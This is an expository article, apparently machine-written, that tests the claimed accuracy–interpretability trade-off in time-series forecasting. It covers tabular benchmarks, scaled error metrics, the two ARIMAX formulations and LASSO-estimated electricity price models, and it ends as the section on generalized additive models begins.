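# Does interpretability cost accuracy in time-series forecasting? ARIMAX, additive models and deep networks compared

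## What the trade-off claims and how forecasts are compared

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values, often with the help of other variables. Power companies forecast electricity demand, retailers forecast sales, and traders forecast prices. Their methods range from equations with a few coefficients, which a person can read and check, to neural networks with millions of weights, which nobody can read in that way. Many people believe that the readable methods must be less accurate, an idea researchers call the accuracy–interpretability trade-off. Much of the evidence for and against it comes from problems other than forecasting.

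Take one forecasting task. Shortly before midnight, a grid operator must predict how much electricity its customers will use in each of the next 24 hours. The operator has several years of hourly demand and a temperature forecast for tomorrow. Temperature is here a *covariate*: a variable other than the series itself that helps to forecast it (economists say "exogenous variable"). The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the forecast reaches, in this case 1 to 24 hours. A readable model for demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow, in gigawatts and with invented coefficients, might be

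$$\hat{y} = 4 + 0.6\,(\text{6 p.m. today}) + 0.3\,(\text{6 p.m. six days ago}) + 0.2\,(\text{degrees below } 15\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C})$$

With 34 gigawatts today, 32 six days ago and an expected 10 °C, the forecast is 4 + 20.4 + 9.6 + 1.0 = 35. One more degree of cold adds 0.2 gigawatts. Such a model is *inherently interpretable* because its equation shows how each input changes the forecast. A neural network passes the same inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and no single weight has a comparable meaning. After training, its users can run a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of a forecast. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that such explanations are approximations and may misstate how the model reached its output.

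To find out which model forecasts better, the operator can test both on past data. It fits both models on data up to 30 November, forecasts 1 December and records the errors, then moves the cut-off forward a day and repeats. This is a *rolling origin* evaluation, which makes forecasts from several successive cut-off dates using only the data available at each one.

### Three claims under one name

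People who assert a trade-off may mean that flexible models can fit more patterns than readable ones, or that they forecast better in practice, or that for a given task no accurate readable model is likely to exist. A little notation keeps these apart. Let $R(f)$ be the expected error of a model $f$ on new data, $\mathcal{F}$ the class of models that a method can produce, $\hat{f}$ the model that it does produce from the data at hand, and $R^*$ the lowest error that any model could reach. Then

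$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \Big[\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f) - R^*\Big] + \Big[R(\hat f) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R(f)\Big]$$

Statisticians call the left bracket approximation error and the right one estimation error. If one class of models contains another, the larger class cannot have a higher approximation error. For example, a method that can draw any curve can also draw any straight line. This is true by definition, but it does not establish which class forecasts more accurately.

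Performance in practice depends on the sum of the bracketed terms. Estimation error tends to be larger for more flexible model classes and to shrink with more data. For example, a network with thousands of weights can reproduce three years of monthly sales exactly and still forecast the next month worse than a straight line.

The claim that no accurate readable model exists is about approximation error alone, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Someone who tries a linear regression, finds it inaccurate and switches to a network has tested only one kind of readable model. Many others remain untried, and a single accurate one would refute the claim for that task.

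### The argument against assuming a trade-off, and the argument for it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known attack on this assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), where she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She discussed a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. She labelled the chart fictional and argued that such smooth curves are atypical of applications with meaningful input variables. She also thought the belief was harmful, because researchers who expect an interpretable model to fail do not try to build one. She conceded that some high-stakes domains might need a complete black box. Her argument is therefore that anyone who wants to use one should first show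 that an interpretable model cannot match it.

Interpretable models may be able to match black boxes because of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: on many datasets, very different models reach almost the same accuracy. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose error is within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains why a large Rashomon set may well include a simple model, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses the effect to explain why, and when, interpretable models perform as well as black boxes. If only a few models come close to the best, this argument gives no reason to expect an interpretable one among them.

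Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) counters with the experience of Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac. Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 input characteristics did equally well on test data. He tried many ways of adding complexity and gained nothing. His additive models even beat the black boxes, possibly because they were easier to troubleshoot. That explanation deserves some weight, since a benchmark with a frozen dataset doesn't measure whether a model helps its user find errors in the data. Still, this is one practitioner's account of one kind of data, and loan repayment is a noisy outcome, which leaves many models about equally accurate.

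The reason to expect a trade-off is that inputs can interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. A generalized additive model (GAM) builds its forecast as a sum of separate curves, usually one per input. Suppose demand is 20 gigawatts on a warm night, 22 on a cold night, 30 on a warm evening and 36 on a cold evening. Cold adds 2 gigawatts at night and 6 in the evening, but a model that adds one number for the hour and another for the temperature must give cold the same effect at both hours. The least-squares fit sets that effect at 4 gigawatts and misses all four values by 1 gigawatt. This is approximation error, which comes from the model's additive form, so more data will not remove it.

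A joint term for hour and temperature fixes this example, and a person can still read it as a surface or a heat map. This remedy no longer works when three or more variables act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that GAMs lose accuracy in exchange for interpretability on datasets where high-order interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when datasets are small. If this reasoning is right, the flexible model should become more accurate than the additive one as data accumulate, because estimation error shrinks for both models while approximation error remains.

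### What ordinary tables show

The large comparisons so far use tabular data, in which each row is a case (a house, a borrower) and each column an attribute. To read them on one scale, define the *accuracy gap* as the difference in error between the best interpretable model and the best deep network on the same task, as a percentage of the interpretable model's error:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{interpretable}} - E_{\text{network}}}{E_{\text{interpretable}}}$$

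A positive gap means the network is more accurate. "Deep network" here means any neural network with at least one hidden layer.

In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five GAM-type models with six familiar ones on twelve datasets. Seven datasets were for classification and five for regression, which predicts a number, as forecasting does. The familiar models were linear or logistic regression, a decision tree, a neural network and three methods that combine many trees, including XGBoost. Black boxes had the best score on eight datasets and GAMs on five, with some overlap. Zschech and colleagues called the differences marginal and concluded that there is no strict trade-off.

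Their regression results look different in relative terms. On all five datasets, the best interpretable model was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns its curves with boosted trees and here also used ten pairwise terms. The errors below are root mean squared errors. The percentages are calculated from them with the formula above, with the best black box replacing the network in the last column.

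| Dataset | EBM | Neural network | Best black box | Gap to network | Gap to best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.093 (random forest) | −28% | −12% |
| Student grades | 0.730 | 0.781 | 0.712 (random forest) | −7% | 2% |
| Crime rates | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.319 (random forest) | −13% | −3% |
| Hourly bike rentals | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.041 (XGBoost) | −32% | 32% |
| California house values | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.163 (XGBoost) | −18% | 10% |

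The EBM beat the neural network every time. On bike rentals, XGBoost's error was almost a third lower than the EBM's, although the absolute difference of 0.019 looks trivial. The EBM's wins are somewhat suspect because the models ran with default or recommended settings, and neural networks often need tuning.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), a team overlapping with the earlier one, dealt with that objection in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They tested seven GAMs against seven common models on twenty datasets, searching extensively over settings in 68,500 model runs. They again found no strict trade-off for tabular data. A few wins for the GAMs are enough to refute a strict trade-off, but they leave open whether interpretability reduces accuracy on average.

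The January 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues is much larger, with 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 of them for regression. It includes no black-box models, so it cannot measure the trade-off, but it does show how much the choice of interpretable model affects accuracy. In regression, EBMs ranked first, symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was in the next group, and plain linear models were near the bottom. In classification, no stable order emerged. A regression study that uses linear regression as its only interpretable model will therefore tend to overstate the accuracy lost to interpretability. However, the differences between methods were smaller when one input correlated strongly with the target, as yesterday's value often does in forecasting.

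The best evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy is recent and comes from TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its standings for 99 methods at the end of October 2026. For each method, the benchmark reports the percentage by which the best method's error is lower, averaged over datasets. This figure is 20.6% for a tuned and ensembled EBM (several fitted versions combined), and 16.4% on the 13 regression datasets. For the top-ranked method, Kumo-Tabular, the figures are 4.4% and 0.7%. Kumo-Tabular is a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on many datasets and then applied to new ones. On regression, its error is thus roughly 16% lower than the EBM's. The benchmark's figures imply a regression gap of about 10% between the EBM and RealMLP, a conventional network with tuning and ensembling, but another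 tuned network, FastaiMLP, did slightly worse than the EBM.

These numbers are more consistent with the earlier studies than they seem. The strongest competing models of 2026 did not exist in 2022, and a relative measure makes small differences more visible. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) supports simple models by citing an older result by Hand, that they often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining difference also looks larger in relative terms. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in error compared with a trivial rule. If a complex model cuts an error of 100 to 40, a simple model with 90% of that improvement cuts it to 46, so the complex model's error is 13% lower. On tabular regression, then, the best current networks have an edge over the best-known additive model, but many ordinary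 networks have little or none.

### Why tables do not settle forecasting

Rows in a standard table are independent cases without an order. Observations in a time series come in sequence and depend on each other, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes, so a forecasting model needs past values among its inputs or some other means of carrying the past forward. Dependence can change which method wins. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) reports a clean demonstration with artificial data from the rule

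$$Z_t = a + bX_t + cY_t^2 + \phi Z_{t-1}$$

where $\phi$ sets how strongly each value depends on the one before. At $\phi = 0$, TabPFN-TS, a tabular foundation model adapted to series, forecast best. As $\phi$ rose towards 0.8, Chronos-2, a foundation model built for time series, increasingly outperformed it. Neither model is interpretable, so the experiment does not bear on the trade-off directly, but it shows that a ranking from tables need not survive the move to series.

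Dependence also makes the usual test less reliable for forecasting, since most tabular studies divide the rows without regard to time. Purucker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, describe two analysts with the same table of card transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can test a model on a random sample of rows. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions, and a random sample would overstate the accuracy of any model that exploits information from later dates. The bike rentals in the table above are an hourly series, and Zschech and colleagues scored them by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data in turn serves as the test set and the rest as training data. Most of the test hours therefore had later hours in the training data. The error of 0.041 measures how well XGBoost estimates missing hours within a known period, and may not be a good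 guide to how well it would forecast the following week.

The future can differ from the past in other ways, such as a recession, a new tariff or a record heat wave. A flexible model can go wrong in more ways outside the range of its training data. When Billa and colleagues deliberately made test data differ from training data by holding out a quarter of the range of target values, the overall ranking of methods mostly held, but polynomial regression and decision trees did relatively worse and simple penalised linear models were more robust. Purucker and colleagues caution against attributing too much to time order alone. In their benchmark of 142 datasets, tabular foundation models did worse than tuned conventional methods on time-ordered data, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for dataset size. Of the time-ordered datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 rows. None of their eleven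 models was a GAM, and they excluded forecasting datasets because these rest on different assumptions and need different validation.

A table also supplies every input for every row, whereas a forecaster often lacks the future values of the inputs. Tomorrow's temperature is known only from a forecast, which has its own error, and next month's competitor prices may not be available in any form. *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, includes covariates in 42 of them. *From Tables to Time* (2025) tests TabPFN-TS only on the 30 tasks in which the covariates' future values are available, because the model cannot use covariates properly without them. If an evaluation gives each model the temperature that later occurred instead of the forecast available at the time, the model that relies most on temperature will look more accurate than it would be in practice.

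### Scoring a forecast

An average error of one gigawatt is small for a large country and ruinous for a small one. Forecasters therefore divide a model's error by that of a simple reference, usually the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point of the last season. Let $y_1,\dots,y_T$ be the training series, $m$ the length of the season (24 for hourly data with a daily cycle) and $h$ the number of forecasts to score. The mean absolute scaled error is

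$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|y_{T+j}-\hat y_{T+j}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

The root mean squared scaled error uses squares, and so punishes a few large misses more than many small ones:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(y_{T+j}-\hat y_{T+j}\right)^2}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left(y_t-y_{t-m}\right)^2}}$$

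Both denominators come from the training period. The relative mean absolute error takes its denominator from the test period instead, where $\hat y^{\,\text{naive}}$ is the naive forecast for the same hours:

$$\text{rMAE} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|y_{T+j}-\hat y_{T+j}\right|}{\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left|y_{T+j}-\hat y^{\,\text{naive}}_{T+j}\right|}$$

Lower is better for all three, and a value below one beats the reference.

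For example, if an operator reads demand four times a day, $m = 4$. The readings are 20, 30, 36 and 28 gigawatts on Monday and 22, 33, 38 and 29 on Tuesday. The changes between the two days are 2, 3, 2 and 1, and their mean, 2.0, is the denominator of the MASE. For Wednesday, a model forecasts 22, 34, 41 and 30, and the true values are 21, 36, 42 and 30. The absolute errors are 1, 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.0, so the MASE is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50. The RMSSE is √(1.5 / 4.5) ≈ 0.58. Repeating Tuesday's values would have given a mean absolute error of 2.25 gigawatts, so the rMAE is 1.0 / 2.25 ≈ 0.44.

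If a network's mean error for Wednesday were 0.8 gigawatts, the accuracy gap would be 20% whether computed from gigawatts, MASE or rMAE, because on a single series MASE and rMAE divide both models' errors by the same number. Using squared errors or averaging over many series can change the gap, and sometimes which model ranks first.

A gap of a few percent may also be due to chance. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average difference between two models' losses over the test period is further from zero than chance would explain, allowing for correlation between neighbouring errors. A small p-value means that equally accurate models would rarely produce an average difference this large, but the difference may still be too small to matter.

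## ARIMAX and other linear models with covariates

The operator's equation for demand at 6 p.m. tomorrow, which adds fractions of past demand to an adjustment for cold weather, is a small linear forecasting model. Statisticians usually build such models from the parts of ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average). ARIMAX is ARIMA with covariates, and the X stands for "exogenous". The name is used for two different models, and the meaning of a covariate's coefficient depends on which one is used.

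### From autoregression to seasonal ARIMA

An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values. With one lag it is

$$y_t = c + \phi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise: errors that average zero and are unrelated to one another. If $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1, the series keeps returning to the level $c/(1-\phi)$. With $c = 20$ and $\phi = 0.6$ that level is 50, and after a value of 60 the next forecasts are 56, 53.6 and 52.2. Each step closes 40% of the remaining distance.

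Many series have no level to return to. For example, a share price drifts unpredictably, and a growing city's demand rises from year to year. The usual remedy is differencing, in which the modeller replaces each value with its change from the previous one, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, fits the autoregression to the changes, and adds the forecast changes to the last observed value. The word "integrated" in ARIMAX's full name refers to this addition.

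A moving-average term corrects the forecast by a fraction $\theta$ of the last error:

$$y_t = c + \phi y_{t-1} + \theta \varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If $\theta = 0.3$ and today's demand was 4 gigawatts above its forecast, the moving-average term raises tomorrow's forecast by 1.2 gigawatts. The autoregressive term also carries over part of that error. Hamaker and Mulder (2026) work out the combined effect in *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*. Yesterday's error changes today's value by $\phi + \theta$ times its size, and the error from the day before changes it by $(\phi + \theta)\phi$ times its size. With $\phi = 0.6$, these multipliers are 0.9 and 0.54.

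Seasonal terms apply the same devices at a distance of one season, $m$ steps. For daily data with a weekly pattern, $m = 7$. The full model is easiest to write with the backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one step, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$:

$$\phi(B)\,\Phi(B^m)\,(1-B)^d(1-B^m)^D\, y_t = c + \theta(B)\,\Theta(B^m)\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\phi$, $\Phi$, $\theta$ and $\Theta$ are polynomials of order $p$, $P$, $q$ and $Q$, and $d$ and $D$ count the ordinary and seasonal differences. Because the polynomials multiply, they create terms that nobody put in deliberately. A daily coefficient of 0.6 and a weekly one of 0.3 give

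$$y_t = c + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + 0.3\,y_{t-7} - 0.18\,y_{t-8} + \varepsilon_t$$

The −0.18 coefficient on demand eight days ago subtracts the part of last week's value that the day before it already explained. It does not mean that high demand eight days ago lowers demand today, so even a pure ARIMA equation takes some training to read.

### Choosing the orders and fitting the coefficients

Forecasters often let a program decide how many terms of each kind to include. R's auto.arima function first chooses the number of differences. According to *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, it does this by applying the KPSS test repeatedly, and it allows at most two differences. KPSS is a unit-root test, which checks whether a series wanders without a fixed level. Its null hypothesis is that the series is stationary, roughly that it fluctuates in the same way around the same level throughout, and a large statistic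 is evidence against this. For Google's share price in 2015, *Chapter 10 ARIMA models* reports a statistic of 3.56, far beyond the 1% critical value. After one difference the statistic is 0.0989, so one difference is enough. For seasonal differences, the function now uses a measure of how strong the seasonal pattern is by default, according to Hyndman's documentation, *auto.arima*.

With the differences fixed, the program compares numbers of autoregressive and moving-average terms by the corrected Akaike information criterion:

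$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2K + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

$L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, $K$ is the number of estimated parameters and $T$ is the number of observations. Lower values of the criterion are better. With 36 months of data, a fourth parameter is worthwhile only if it raises $\log L$ by more than 1.27; with 1,000 observations, slightly more than 1 is enough. The criterion cannot be used to choose the number of differences because, as *8.6 Estimation and order selection* explains, differencing changes the data and so makes the likelihoods incomparable. Allowing up to three ordinary terms and one seasonal term of each kind already gives 64 combinations, so auto.arima normally starts from a few models and moves stepwise to their neighbours instead of trying every combination.

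For given orders, the program finds the coefficients that maximise the likelihood, which is nearly the same as minimising the sum of squared one-step errors. Different programs give slightly different estimates.

A model that this procedure selects can forecast well and still have coefficients that mean very little. In *5.8 Estimating the ARMA orders*, auto.arima receives artificial data from an autoregression with two lags and returns a model with two autoregressive and two moving-average terms. Its first autoregressive coefficient is 0.28, with a standard error of 1.13. Factoring the fitted polynomials reveals the reason. The autoregressive side contains the factor $1 + 0.64B$ and the moving-average side contains $1 + 0.63B$, and the two almost cancel. What remains is close to

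$$y_t = c + 0.92\,y_{t-1} - 0.15\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

which a person can read without difficulty: the series is very persistent, with a slight correction for the last error. The four printed coefficients hide this. Anyone who wants to interpret an automatically chosen ARIMA model should look at the response to a shock over time and not at the coefficients one by one.

### The two models called ARIMAX

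Suppose a town's demand at 6 p.m., in megawatts, depends on $x_t$, the number of degrees below 15 °C. *Regression with ARIMA errors* is an ordinary regression on cold in which the part that cold does not explain, $n_t$, follows an ARIMA model. With invented coefficients and a single autoregressive term,

$$y_t = 50 + 2x_t + n_t, \qquad n_t = 0.6\,n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The *lagged-target* form, which textbooks often call ARMAX, has yesterday's demand itself on the right-hand side:

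$$y_t = 20 + 2x_t + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Today it is 5 degrees below 15 °C and demand is 65 megawatts. The operator expects tomorrow to be 8 degrees below. In the regression with ARIMA errors, the intercept and today's cold account for 50 + 10 = 60 megawatts, which leaves $n_t = 5$. Of this, 0.6 × 5 = 3 carries over, so the forecast is 50 + 16 + 3 = 69 megawatts. The lagged-target forecast is 20 + 16 + 0.6 × 65 = 75 megawatts.

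Eliminating $n_t$ from the regression shows where the 6 megawatts come from:

$$y_t = 20 + 2x_t - 1.2\,x_{t-1} + 0.6\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This equation adds one term to the lagged-target equation, $-1.2\,x_{t-1}$, which equals −6 at 5 degrees. The term removes the effect of today's cold from today's demand before the rest carries over to tomorrow. Without it, the effect of a cold day would also carry over. The table gives the extra demand, in megawatts, from one additional degree of cold.

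| Model | Change | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with ARIMA errors | one day only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression with ARIMA errors | lasting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lagged target | one day only | 2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Lagged target | lasting | 2 | 3.2 | 3.92 | 4.35 | 5 |

The last figure is $2(1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots) = 2/(1-0.6) = 5$. In general, the long-run effect is the covariate's coefficient divided by one minus the sum of the autoregressive coefficients. The operator's equation for 6 p.m. tomorrow includes lagged values of the target. Its coefficient of 0.2 gigawatts per degree is correct for tomorrow, but a lasting one-degree drop in temperature would eventually add 0.2/(1 − 0.6 − 0.3) = 2 gigawatts, ten times as much.

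Rob Hyndman, the statistician who wrote auto.arima, prefers regression with ARIMA errors to ARIMAX because its coefficients keep their usual meaning and the two models differ little in forecasting performance. R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) reposts his explanation, and MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations* gives the same advice. However, Hamaker and Mulder's *Dynamic regression* (2026) argues that the two models produce different patterns and in general will not fit the same data equally well. They coincide only in special cases, for instance when there is no autoregression or when the covariate is time.

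A simulation in *SARIMAX and ARIMA*, a documentation page for the Python library statsmodels, helps to decide between these views. It generates 5,000 observations from a regression with autoregressive errors, a covariate effect of 3 and an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8. Regression with ARIMA errors estimates these two values as 3.02 and 0.80. The lagged-target form estimates 3.03 and 0.18, so the long-run formula gives an effect of 3.7 instead of the true 3. The simulation's settings also imply that this form has larger one-step forecast errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, compared with 1 for the correct form.

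The covariate in that simulation jumps at random from one period to the next, so leaving out $x_{t-1}$ makes the forecasts less accurate. Temperature changes more slowly. When $x_{t-1}$ is nearly equal to $x_t$, the town's $2x_t - 1.2x_{t-1}$ is nearly $0.8x_t$, and a lagged-target model with a coefficient of 0.8 would forecast almost as well. Hyndman's claim about forecasts therefore holds for smooth covariates, but the two models' coefficients for the same effect can then be 0.8 and 2. Adding $x_{t-1}$ to the lagged-target model avoids the loss of accuracy because the equation then includes both models as special cases. Transfer function models also let each covariate's effect build up and fade at its own rate.

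Readers cannot tell which model a program fits from its name alone. In statsmodels, ARIMA and SARIMAX fit regressions with ARIMA errors, while AutoReg fits the lagged-target form. The R packages stats, forecast and fable all use ARIMA errors when the user supplies covariates, according to CRAN's *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series*. If a comparison with neural networks gives only the label "ARIMAX", readers have to look up the software before interpreting a coefficient.

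In any time-series regression, ordinary least squares treats the error $n_t$ as white noise. If it is not, according to the lecture slides *10 dynamic regression*, the coefficients are no longer the best available estimates and their p-values are usually too small, so irrelevant covariates look important. If the errors are non-stationary, the modeller must difference both the target and the covariates. *9.2 Regression with ARIMA errors in R* shows that the differenced model, $y'_t = \beta x'_t + n'_t$, is the original regression without its constant, so $\beta$ keeps its meaning.

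Even a correctly estimated coefficient shows how the forecast changes when a covariate rises by one unit, but not necessarily how the outcome would change if somebody raised that covariate. *14 Multivariate Models* makes this distinction. If a shop cuts prices only before Christmas, its sales model will have a large coefficient on price cuts. That coefficient may work well for forecasting December sales but be a poor guide to whether to offer a discount in March.

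### LEAR: 247 regressors for every hour

ARIMAX models usually have a handful of covariates. Forecasters of electricity prices have moved to much larger linear equations. In a European day-ahead market, an auction around midday sets the prices for all 24 hours of the following day at once. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, describe the LASSO-estimated autoregression, or LEAR, which they consider arguably the most accurate linear model for this task. It has a separate equation for each hour $h$ of day $d$:

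$$p_{d,h} = \sum_{k\in\{1,2,3,7\}}\sum_{i=1}^{24} a_{k,i}\,p_{d-k,i} \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{k\in\{0,1,7\}}\sum_{i=1}^{24} b_{j,k,i}\,x^{j}_{d-k,i} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i z_{d,i} \;+\; \varepsilon_{d,h}$$

The first sum contains all 24 prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, 96 regressors in total. The second contains hourly forecasts of two covariates, such as demand and wind generation, for the day itself, the day before and a week before, 144 in total. The last seven regressors are indicators for the day of the week. Each hour has its own set of 247 coefficients.

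Least squares cannot handle this when data are scarce. Eight weeks contain only 56 observations of the 6 p.m. price, so infinitely many sets of 247 coefficients would fit them perfectly. The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Writing all 247 as $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{247}$, it minimises

$$\sum_{d}\left(p_{d,h} - \hat p_{d,h}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{247} |\theta_i|$$

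A case with one regressor, scaled so that its squares sum to one, shows why the LASSO can set coefficients to exactly zero. If least squares gives $b$, the LASSO moves it towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if $b$ is already within $\lambda/2$ of zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a coefficient of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and one of 0.15 becomes 0. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer regressors in the model. The remaining coefficients are too small as estimates of effects, but the forecaster accepts this distortion in return for lower estimation error.

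Lago and colleagues re-estimate the whole model each day, including $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$, they use an algorithm that computes the solutions for all penalty values and score them by the Akaike criterion. They then fit the coefficients with a second algorithm. In their tests, this did about as well as cross-validation with about a tenth of the computation. They repeat the fit on the last 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years of data and average the four forecasts. The short windows let the forecast adapt quickly when the market changes, and the long ones provide enough data for stable estimates.

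### How readable LEAR remains

Each of the four fits is a sum of coefficients times inputs, so a trader can list exactly what every input contributed to the forecast of tomorrow's 6 p.m. price. A post-hoc explanation of a network is not exact in this way. But the trader has many coefficients to review. Each window has 5,928 across the 24 hours, and the four windows together have 23,712, before the LASSO removes many of them. The coefficients also change when the model is refitted the next day.

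The units also make the coefficients harder to interpret. Prices spike and sometimes fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined, so Lago and colleagues apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is roughly linear near zero and roughly logarithmic for large values. A coefficient then describes a change on the transformed scale, and the size of that change in euros depends on the price level. Once the forecasts are converted back to euros, their average across windows no longer corresponds to one linear equation.

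Correlation between predictors is a bigger problem for interpretation. Suppose yesterday's prices at 6 p.m. and 7 p.m. were always identical. Coefficients of 0.8 and 0, of 0 and 0.8, or of 0.4 and 0.4 would then give the same forecasts and the same penalties, so the LASSO criterion would not favor any of them. Real prices differ, so there is a unique best answer, but a small change in the data can move it from one hour to the other. Daily re-estimation replaces one observation in 56 in the eight-week window but only one in about 1,460 in the four-year window, so the selection should be least stable in the short windows. A trader could see the 6 p.m. price drop out of the equation overnight while the forecast hardly changed, which is an example of the Rashomon effect within a single model class.

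Hamaker and Mulder use an artificial example to show that individual lags can mislead. They generate a person's daily happiness from the same day's sunshine, and both series are strongly persistent. Yesterday's sunshine then correlates more strongly with today's happiness than today's sunshine does, although yesterday's sunshine has no direct effect.

A zero coefficient is equally easy to misread as a sign that the variable doesn't matter. Gas-fired plants often set the electricity price, yet *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (Sgarlato, 2023) cites an experiment in which LEAR's selection removed fuel prices from its two largest variants. Fuel prices usually change slowly, so yesterday's electricity prices already reflect them. In the European gas crisis they changed abruptly, and Sgarlato thinks including them might have helped then.

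Groups of coefficients are safer to interpret than single ones. In the example of the two evening prices, the coefficients sum to 0.8 whichever solution the LASSO returns. Similarly, a trader who wants to know how wind affects the price forecast can raise the wind forecast for all 24 hours together and record the change in the predicted price. This is also more realistic than changing one hour, since the wind rarely picks up for a single hour. The result describes one day's model, and repeating the test over several weeks would show whether it holds. LEAR is inherently interpretable, but a stable account of the market requires grouping the coefficients and repeating the test.

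### Where linear models break

A model that is linear in temperature cannot fit a curved relationship between temperature and demand. If a city uses 40 gigawatts at 0 °C, 30 at 15 °C and 40 at 30 °C, because people heat in winter and cool in summer, the least-squares line through these points is flat at 36.7 gigawatts, as though temperature had no effect. Replacing temperature with two inputs, degrees below 15 and degrees above 15, lets the model fit all three points exactly while staying linear in its coefficients, but the modeller has to know roughly where the curve bends. Sgarlato uses this kind of knowledge for wind power, adjusting wind speed to rotor height and passing it through a turbine's power curve before the regression. For the relation between price and residual load, the demand left after renewable generation, Sgarlato uses isotonic regression, which can fit a curve of any shape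 that never falls.

Interactions are a similar problem, which LEAR partly solves. Each hour has its own equation, so cold can raise the forecast by different amounts at night and in the evening, which the additive model of hour and temperature could not represent. Within one hour's equation, however, an extra gigawatt of wind has the same effect on the transformed price whether demand is low or close to the limit of available capacity. A modeller can add the product of wind and demand as a regressor, but doing so for every pair among the 240 price and covariate inputs would mean 28,680 products, far more than the LASSO could reliably select from with a few hundred or even a thousand days of data.

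The coefficients can also change over time. When power plants close, the same demand leads to a higher price, so data from before the closures make the forecasts less accurate. Sgarlato describes an earlier forecasting study that had to drop available capacity as an input because its relationship to price did not hold in later years. A shorter training window removes outdated observations but makes the estimates less precise, since a model with a separate equation for each hour of the day has only 365 observations per equation in a year. Other models have the same problem, and a network that needs more data has fewer ways to avoid it. Linear models at least take little computation to re-estimate every day.

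The most practical limitation is that errors in the covariates' forecasts carry over into the model's forecast. If the town's temperature forecast is 3 degrees too cold on two successive days, the regression with ARIMA errors overshoots by 6 megawatts on both days. The lagged-target model overshoots by 6 megawatts and then by 9.6, because it uses its first forecast to make its second. LEAR's inputs for the coming day are also forecasts, such as those of demand and wind generation, so its measured accuracy already includes their errors.

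Sgarlato tested whether German electricity price forecasts improve when a model first predicts intermediate quantities such as demand. One LEAR model predicted prices directly from weather forecasts. Another used the weather to forecast demand, wind and solar generation and net imports, and then used those forecasts to predict the price. A third model fed the residual load into an estimated supply curve. Between October 2022 and April 2023, intermediate forecasts combined with supply curves reduced the root mean squared error, in normalised units, by up to 0.1 in daytime hours compared with the direct model. The clearest gains came on the first day ahead, from averaging the direct model with the structured ones. The evidence is limited to one turbulent winter in one market, but the gain came from building knowledge of how the market works into steps that a person can inspect separately.

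## Generalized additive models for time series

A linear model can follow the bend in the relation between temperature and demand only if the modeller knows roughly where the bend lies. A generalized additive model estimates the whole curve from the data:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y_t]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_{t,1}) + f_2(x_{t,2}) + \dots + f_D(x_{t,D})$$

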